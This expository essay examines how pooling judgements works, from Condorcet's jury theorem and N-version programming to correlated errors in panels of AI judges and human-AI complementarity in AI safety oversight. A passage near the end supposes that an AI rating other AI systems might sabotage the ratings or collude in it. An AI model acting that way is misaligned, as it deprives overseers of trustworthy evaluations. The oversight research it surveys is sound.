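Goldman's five kinds of evidence work differently when one of the experts is an AI system. Suppose the official asks a chatbot which of the two error rates is right. It can argue fluently for either answer, so she learns little from the quality of its argument. If she asks again in ten new conversations and gets the same reply, she has still consulted only one source. Its scores on standard tests are a kind of credential, but those tests may not cover disability claims. The chatbot has no career to protect, but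 the company that built it has commercial interests, which outside auditors can only partly examine.

A track record is still the best evidence, and in one respect it is easier to get for a chatbot than for a human expert, because the official can ask the chatbot hundreds of questions with known answers in an afternoon. But the record applies only to the version tested, and a company can replace the underlying model without changing the chatbot's name. A human expert with twenty good years behind her is unlikely to change so suddenly. The ministry would have to keep its questions secret, so that developers could not train a model on the answers, and test each new version on them before relying on it.

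## When pooling many judgements beats a single judge

An official who cannot tell which of two experts is right might ask ten more people and follow the majority. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet worked out conditions under which this helps. His jury theorem explains how a group can be much more or much less reliable than its members.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

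The theorem is about questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every judge has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the judges are independent, so knowing whether one is right reveals nothing about the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that, under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability approaching 100 per cent.

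If n judges are each right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of this expression for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n:

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. With eleven judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the sum runs from six correct judges to eleven, and the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each judge is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 37 per cent of the time with eleven judges and about 16 per cent with 101.

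Pooling repeated votes from one AI model can also reduce accuracy when most of the votes are wrong. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a model judged nine times whether coding work met each of a set of criteria. On about a fifth of the criteria, most of its nine answers were wrong. For these criteria, a single vote was right 10.5 per cent of the time, while a majority of seven votes was right only 2.4 per cent of the time.

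Judges who do well on average can still share a blind spot. Suppose eleven inspectors examine machine parts. On nine parts in ten, each inspector independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The tenth has a defect that looks harmless, and each inspector has only a 10 per cent chance of recognising it. Overall, each inspector is right 73 per cent of the time. The majority is right about 89 per cent of the time, whereas the formula would predict 95 per cent from that individual average. Adding more inspectors could not raise the majority's accuracy above 90 per cent.

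Voting does worse than a single inspector on the hidden defects. One inspector would catch one in ten of them, but a majority vote of the eleven would catch only about three in 10,000.

A secret ballot stops judges from copying one another, but it doesn't make them independent. They may still have read the same misleading test report, learned the same method at university, or worked in the same noisy room. In more realistic versions of the theorem, which allow for such shared influences, larger groups still tend to do better. But even a huge group can be wrong, because it can be no more reliable than the evidence its members share.

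### How much another judge adds

Error correlation, written r, measures how far two judges are wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. For judges with error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong as:

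p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two inspectors each misjudged 20 parts in 100 and their errors were independent, they would both misjudge about 4 of the 100 parts. If their errors were correlated at r = 0.4, they would both misjudge about 10.

The effective number of judges is how many fully independent judges a panel is worth. For n judges with an average error correlation of r, it is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

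Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of their error, a measure of its random spread, by n. If the errors have correlation r, averaging divides the variance only by n / (1 + (n − 1)r), a formula from survey statistics that gives the effective number of judges. Nine judges with r = 0.4 are equivalent to 9 / 4.2, or about two, independent judges. Adding more judges would help little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 here. The formula is only a rough guide for majority votes, and it does not measure the judges' accuracy.

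### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers who design safety-critical software have tried to get independent judgements through N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result, so one programmer's mistake should do no harm.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program really fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight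 and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared teacher cannot be the whole explanation.

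More than one student made the same geometry mistake. Each program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which it could do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but these students checked only one of the two cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places.

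The programmers were students and the programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume the versions fail independently, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents attempted 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the agent, the model or the programming language did not remove the overlap. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle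 can enclose them if they form a long, flat triangle.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and much of the benefit came from outvoting it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which twelve models were given 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

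### Backup systems and second opinions

A small correlation between failures matters most when failures are rare. If a system and its backup each fail once in 100 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, both fail together about once in 900. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a system its designers had tripled for safety.

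Testing cannot easily rule out such a correlation. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. To confirm that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to test it for about a billion hours in total, or more than 100,000 years.

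A backup is most useful when it differs from the main system in whatever is most likely to fail. If a waterworks adds a second chlorine sensor of the same make, both may drift in the same direction. A meter on the chlorine tank is a better check because it measures something else. Similarly, a second doctor who reads the same blurred scan may make the same mistake as the first, even if the patient keeps the first opinion secret. A different kind of scan would give the second doctor new evidence.

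Two separately written versions of a program can also serve as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that set the signals to red if the two versions disagreed. This works well where stopping is safe, but the signals stay green if both versions make the same mistake.

### Panels of AI judges

AI developers often use one model to grade the output of another, and some use a panel of models, hoping that their errors will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

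Kohli recorded which sentence pairs each model got wrong and calculated the error correlation for all 36 pairings of models. The average was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (95 per cent confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). A second method, which does not assume that errors are about equally correlated across all pairings, gave 2.16. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

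The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. In a simulation, independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94 per cent. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the models may have shared a defensible reading that most people did not share. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

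Juries of small models did no better than the best single model. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Each model made 64,824 judgements about whether answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct, with a reference answer for comparison. The best model was right 89.55 per cent of the time. The best of the ten possible three-member juries from the top five models was right 89.61 per cent of the time, a difference too small to mean anything.

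A jury's majority vote can even overrule a member that found the correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

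Newer models and models of different designs also tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with a system that gives only a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. On 84 of that system's most confident errors in grading material such as essays and dialogues, three language models gave the same answer as the system 96 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. Human graders had also disagreed about many of these cases, so not all of the "errors" were clear mistakes.

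Choosing better models may not help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Choosing models from different developers can bring only a small gain. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 by one measure. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and by another measure it rose slightly.

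Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An overseer asks two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The method misses consistent errors, such as when both models answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

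### Forecasting tournaments

The best evidence that pooling works in practice comes from forecasting. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a tournament in which five university-based groups forecast political and economic events, usually a few months ahead. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, included Philip Tetlock, whose earlier study had found that experts were poor at long-term political forecasting. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), by Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, covers the first two years.

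The project assigned thousands of volunteers at random to work alone or in teams, and scored each forecast by how far its probability was from what happened. Team members were more accurate than people working alone, by about 23 per cent in the first year according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015). After each year the project put the top 2 per cent of forecasters into elite teams, which did better still. Pooling was only part of the reason, because team members also discussed their evidence and the elite teams were made up of unusually good and keen forecasters.

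The project also combined the forecasts by computer, giving more weight to people with good records and then moving the combined probability closer to 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50 per cent for an event, and each finds a different, independent clue that raises the probability to 70 per cent. Someone who had both clues should put it at about 84 per cent, so a simple average of 70 is too cautious. But if both clues came from the same newspaper article, 70 per cent would be right. The right adjustment therefore depends on how much of their evidence the forecasters share.

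These conditions were favourable because the questions had clear answers within months, which let the project identify people whose judgements were accurate and reward them. People who assess a new technology's risk of rare accidents have no such record of accuracy to draw on.

### Seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people see one another's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, and had them answer each question five times. Between rounds, some students saw the other estimates in their group or the group's average. These students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average became no more accurate.

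Simon Farrell reanalysed the data the same year and found that the individual students had improved. Both findings can be true, because of an exact relationship between a group's error and its members' errors:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

If the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130, their squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650. The variance of the guesses is 625. The average guess is 105, and its squared error is 25, which is 650 minus 625. When people copy one another, their individual errors may shrink, but the variance shrinks too, so the average guess can end up no more accurate than before.

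Social influence can also make a group's average more accurate. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola let people revise their estimates after seeing the average answer of a few others. When everyone had equal influence, the group's average improved, because people whose first estimates were accurate tended to change them less and so pulled the others towards the truth. When everyone could see the same person's answer, the group moved towards that answer whether or not it was accurate.

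A director who speaks first in a meeting may have the same effect. An organisation can reduce this risk by asking everyone to write down an estimate before the meeting and keeping those estimates, which also record any disagreement that later disappears.

### Whether diversity beats ability

If shared errors are so harmful, an organisation might do better with a varied group than with its best people. Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known case for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their computer simulation, problem solvers searched a ring of 2,000 points for the highest value. Each solver had its own short list of step sizes and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. When one got stuck, the next continued from that point. A group of ten randomly chosen solvers did slightly better than the ten best individuals,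 because the best ones used similar steps and got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that for every answer except the best, some solver in the pool can find a better one. If the pool is very large, the top performers are all copies of the best solver and get stuck where that solver does. A large enough random group contains every type of solver, so someone can always improve the answer until the group reaches the best one.

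In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as stated and argued that, once repaired, it is trivial, because its assumptions already guarantee that the random group succeeds and the copies fail. She attributed the simulation's result to the known advantages of randomness in computer searches. She also objected to people citing the theorem in favour of diversity in universities and workplaces, because nothing in the mathematics represents human beings or their backgrounds.

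Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that differences between the solvers do explain the simulation's result. But Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found the same year that the result depends on the problem. On Hong and Page's ring, each point's value was random, so a solver that was good on one ring had little advantage on another. When neighbouring points had similar values, groups of the best solvers could do better. Thompson is right that the theorem cannot show that diverse groups of people outperform able ones. Its central assumption, that someone can always improve a wrong answer, also fails when everyone shares a blind spot.

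Whether a more varied panel is worth having depends on how often each judge is wrong and how often their errors coincide. Suppose an overseer's first judge is wrong on 10 per cent of cases. One candidate for second judge is equally accurate, but its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the first judge's. Another is wrong on 30 per cent of cases but makes independent errors. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the first judge and the more accurate candidate would both be wrong 46 times, while the first judge and the less accurate candidate would both be wrong 30 times. But the second pair would disagree 340 times instead of 108, and someone would have to settle each disagreement. The overseer can estimate all these figures by giving all three judges the same cases with known answers.

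## Combining human and AI judgements

An overseer who wants a second judge alongside an AI system could choose a person, who may make mistakes on different cases from the AI. *Complementarity* means that a human and an AI together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. It requires that the human is right on some cases where the AI is wrong, and that someone can tell which cases those are.

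Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define the quantities involved. The *opportunity* is the share of cases in which the human is right and the AI is wrong. The *risk* is the share in which the human is wrong and the AI is right. An *ideal selector* takes the correct answer whenever either of them has it. Nobody could build one, since it would have to know the answers already, but it sets the upper limit:

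accuracy of the ideal selector = AI accuracy + opportunity

Suppose an AI is right on 80 cases out of 100 and a human on 70, and the human is right on 8 of the AI's 20 errors. A selector that always chose the better judgement would score 88. But the human is wrong on 18 of the cases the AI got right, so handing every case to the human would gain 8 and lose 18. A real selector improves on the AI alone only if it sends the human more cases from the 8 than from the 18.

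### What experiments had found by 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as a standardised difference, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

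The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, where the combination did worse by 0.27. It did better by 0.19 in tasks such as writing or making images, but only 34 results came from these tasks and the true gain could be zero.

The combination also beat both the human and the AI by 0.46 when the human was better alone, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better alone. One group of researchers had used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. If so,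 this is a problem for oversight, because organisations have most reason to use AI where it is better than their staff.

Almost none of those experiments used generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They report much the same pattern from 420 papers, with human-AI combinations showing a gain of 0.53 over humans alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the human or the AI alone. The estimated loss is based on only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Results were better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

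### A fact-checking task where the combination won

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind combined human and AI judgements in a way that beat the AI alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they built an AI that searched the web and judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of its judgements that agreed with the majority. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of people recruited online was right 80.6 per cent.

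Jain and colleagues then gave people the final say on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. People were right on 71.3 per cent of these and the AI on 60.5 per cent. Using the human judgements added about 30 correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

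They also tried nine ways of helping people with those doubtful sentences. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they did much better if the AI was right and significantly worse if it was wrong. The most effective version showed only the search results and the passages the AI had selected. People who saw these were right on 79.3 per cent of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, up from 71.3 per cent, and did no worse on the others. With this help, the combination reached 91.3 per cent.

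Some of that last gain probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3 per cent with practised raters who had no help. By then, showing raters the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced it.

The success has been hard to repeat on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people and an AI on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The AI scored 68.9 per cent and people 49.9 per cent. Choosing between their answers by confidence gave 69.3 per cent, too small a gain over the AI alone for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and on the deception questions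 the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

### 3,957 questions about AI safety

In the largest study so far, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions from 8 datasets. Some questions asked whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and others whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it as unsafe. Three people answered each question separately, and the study treated them as a committee whose answer was the most common of the three. The committees were right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for the AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

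The two were often right on different questions. These are the results per 1,000 questions:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee right** | 498 | 127 |
| **Committee wrong** | 155 | 220 |

The opportunity was therefore 12.7 per cent, and an ideal selector would have scored 78.0 per cent. If the errors had overlapped only by chance, the opportunity would have been about 22 per cent, so people and Sonnet found many of the same questions hard. Even so, Sonnet's errors overlapped less with people's than with those of a second model, Gemini 3 Flash.

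In one set of reports about insider trading, the committees correctly judged 31 honest messages that Sonnet labelled deceptive, and Sonnet correctly judged two that the committees labelled deceptive. The committees also refused 48 unsafe household tasks that Sonnet would have let the robot perform, whereas Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted.

The opportunity is probably smaller on most other tasks. Shi and colleagues excluded datasets on which a trial model scored 70 per cent or more, to leave room for improvement, and this was the most common reason for exclusion. Stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 are already in use and may have closed some of the gap.

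### What happened when the AI helped

Other people answered the same questions with one of two kinds of AI help. In the first, they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short justification. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

The committees' overall accuracy barely changed. It was 62.5 per cent without help, 61.7 per cent with Sonnet's candidate answers and 64.5 per cent with the smaller questions. But with the candidate answers, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on the questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those Sonnet got right. With the smaller questions, accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on the questions Gemini got wrong, and rose by 11.5 points on those Gemini got right.

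The help did harm that the overall scores do not show. Of the 347 questions in every 1,000 that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right on 127 and committees with candidate answers on about 71. Even a perfect choice between Sonnet's answer and the committee's would therefore reach only about 72 per cent accuracy with candidate answers, instead of 78 per cent without them. On unsafe robot plans, the committees' accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and 84.9 per cent with smaller questions.

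Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time. The smaller questions often left people with little to do. In a set about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96 per cent of these, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

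The comparison between helped and unhelped people is observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate online studies and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. On the robot questions, all the unaided answers came from just 11 people. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so any difference in their effects could be due to the method or the model. On one set of factual questions, the candidate answers came from Sonnet without web search, which may be why accuracy there dropped by 26.3 points.

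Still, these groups did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were following it. A weaker group of people should have done worse on all the questions. The size of the effect is less certain. When Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers, accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong.

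### Choosing between the two answers automatically

Choosing the better unaided answer to each question could still have improved results greatly, so Shi and colleagues tried to make that choice by computer. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they used the selection rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the result upward. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below that of always using the better of the two sources.

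Some combinations helped a little. Across all 3,163 test questions, the best rule for combining Sonnet's judgements with those of unaided committees scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 67.0 for Sonnet alone and 79.1 for an ideal selector.

The rules relied mainly on confidence, which was a poor guide. When a right answer and a wrong answer from Sonnet were paired at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Confidence is least useful when a model is consistently wrong. On 39 of the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times it was asked, so the rule kept that answer even though the committee had the right one.

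### Why people follow AI in some settings and reject it in others

People in these experiments accepted too much of the AI's advice, as in the automation bias described earlier. Other research has found the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts made either by a statistical model or by a human, often themselves. In one task, the forecasts were about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human.

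Judges in criminal courts also reject much algorithmic advice. Many American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to return for trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these scores and concludes that they have had at most a modest effect on decisions. In the first randomised trial in a real court, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time and made about as many errors as judges who did not see it. In Virginia, the influence of such recommendations on sentencing faded over time.

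Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. But a judge who follows 70 per cent of recommendations could be following the wrong ones, and the court often cannot find out, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. Most of the tools are simple points systems based on facts such as age and criminal record, so judges may respond differently to a chatbot that generates arguments for its recommendation.

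Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that a minority made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges seem to have made good use of details in the case file that the algorithm did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address predicts little.

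Two differences between the settings probably explain much of the contrast. First, people in the 2015 experiments saw how the forecasts turned out, so they knew when the model had failed. Someone who reads a plausible answer to a hard question and never learns the truth can't react to a mistake in it. Second, judges have their own information and long experience of deciding without a score, while people recruited online to assess an unfamiliar AI transcript may have little else to rely on. Many overseers of AI are closer to people who never learn the truth and have little else to rely on. One well-publicised failure might make them distrust the AI, and then they would also reject correct advice.

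### Why keep people involved if the AI is more accurate

Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved, even though AI alone often does better than people and AI combined. First, AI abilities are uneven, so a system that is better overall may still fail on cases a person would get right. Second, people's values change, and an AI cannot determine what people want in a new situation unless someone asks them. Third, an AI that rates other AI systems might sabotage the ratings, and societies have far less experience guarding against dishonesty in machines than in people.

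The first reason is a prediction, and it may become less true as AI improves. The second is stronger but limited, because people are inconsistent about their own values and may answer differently when asked again. The third does not depend on people being more accurate than the AI. A reviewer who is usually worse could still be worth having if they would notice the sabotage and not join in.

Jain and colleagues also call complementarity a requirement for human oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. That seems too strong, since an overseer can meet the article's requirements without raising the system's average accuracy. They are more convincing when they warn that organisations will have little reason to keep people involved in most decisions if AI alone keeps outperforming people working with AI.

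### What would have to improve

Any help people receive would have to leave their own judgement intact. The most promising method so far is to show them evidence without a verdict, though this has succeeded only on fact-checking and only with raters who had little practice. Another candidate is to have people record their own answer first, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for AI agents. Shi and colleagues recommend testing both methods on cases where the AI is confidently wrong, because a selector based on confidence never sends those cases to a person.

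Splitting up the task works only if the parts still include the main question. Xu and colleagues had an AI divide up conversations in which another AI might be behaving suspiciously. The first AI's questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none were about whether the behaviour was suspicious. People's help then did not improve accuracy in detecting deception.

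Choosing between a person's judgement and an AI's requires a better signal of when the AI is wrong. An experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared several AI advisers that were all right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often people working with the adviser beat both its score and their own unaided score. An organisation choosing between two equally accurate systems should therefore compare how confident each is when it is wrong.

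Organisations can measure how an AI's help affects their own staff by using cases whose answers they know. They would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the AI, and record the results separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. If the AI is wrong on 5 per cent of cases, a test of 1,000 would contain only about 50 of its errors, so the organisation would need to add more to see whether its reviewers still catch them.

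## How argument exposes errors, in groups and in AI debate

People who argue about a problem sometimes reach an answer that none of them had at the start, whereas a vote can only choose between answers that people already have. AI researchers hope to use argument in a similar way, by having two AI systems criticize each other's claims in front of a person who could not judge those claims without help.

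### Groups and the four cards

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil reported that 9 per cent of students working alone solved Wason's card problem, compared with 75 per cent of groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) gives 70 per cent for the interactive group condition and describes smaller gains in later experiments. Success rose from 9 to 50 per cent in a 2007 experiment by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, and from 20 to 63 per cent in an experiment published in 2016 by Hugo Mercier and colleagues.

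Voting could not have produced these gains. If five people each have a 9 per cent chance of solving the problem, a majority will be right less than 1 per cent of the time. If anyone who had the answer always convinced the rest, the group would succeed about 38 per cent of the time. Moshman and Geil's groups did much better than that, so members of some groups probably worked out the answer together. For example, one member might see that the 4 is useless, and another might see that the 7 could break the rule.

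Groups might also do well by following their most confident member. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested this in 2014 with a problem that requires people to consider two cases. In a well-known problem of this kind, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack is married and looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

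Anyone who hears this argument can check it, even if the speaker is hesitant. Trouche and colleagues found that the exchange of arguments, more than people's confidence, explained why groups did better. Most people do not expect this, and according to Massolo and colleagues, even psychologists who study reasoning underestimate how much discussion helps with the card problem.

### Mercier and Sperber's theory

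Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that reasoning evolved mainly to help people justify themselves to others, persuade them and judge their reasons. On this theory, people working alone look for support for their first answer and stop when they find a passable reason. This is a bad way to find the truth but an efficient way to prepare for a discussion in which others will supply the objections. People are more demanding about other people's arguments, because accepting a bad one could harm them.

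The theory explains why the same students fail alone and succeed together. But their performance is weak evidence of what reasoning evolved to do, since groups could do better simply because their members notice different things. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues instead that human thinking evolved to help people pursue shared goals. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes thinks solitary reasoning is a practice people first learn with others and then carry on in their heads.

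Critics also point out that people reason alone to make plans and find mistakes, and that this would be useful even without an audience. Mercier and Sperber can treat this as a side benefit, but the more such benefits they allow, the harder their theory is to test. Their claim that people judge others' arguments strictly is easier to test, and it does not always hold when people like the conclusion.

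### Where discussion fails

Discussion works best when someone can demonstrate the right answer to the others. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished questions with demonstrable answers from matters of judgement or taste, which have no generally accepted demonstration. A group discussing whether a hiring system should count a gap in someone's career may agree, but no argument will settle the question the way the two cases settle the one about Anne. Other questions, such as how often a new type of reactor will have a serious accident, have a correct answer that nobody present can demonstrate. The group may then simply follow its majority or its most confident member.

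Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Suppose three engineers have to choose between two pumps. Pump A has six advantages and pump B has three. All three engineers know B's advantages, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Each therefore prefers B by three to two. If they start by comparing preferences, they will find that they agree and may never put A's six advantages together. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced experiments of this type in 1985. Li Lu and colleagues reviewed 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when they had to pool information than when every member had all of it.

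Some people keep quiet about what they know. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, although people answering alone almost never got it wrong. Participants went along with the actors much less often if even one other person gave the right answer.

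Discussion can also lead a group into a mistake. Massolo and colleagues studied belief bias, the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. They gave eight short arguments to 239 Argentine students, of whom 119 worked alone and 120 in groups of three to five. One argument had the premises that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and it concluded that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman who did not act.

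The groups judged 81 per cent of the valid arguments correctly, compared with 68 per cent for individuals. But on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, individuals averaged 1.22 correct answers and groups 0.99. Massolo and colleagues suggest that people who like a conclusion look for a situation in which it and the premises are all true. Such a situation doesn't show that the argument is valid, but several people searching together are more likely to find one.

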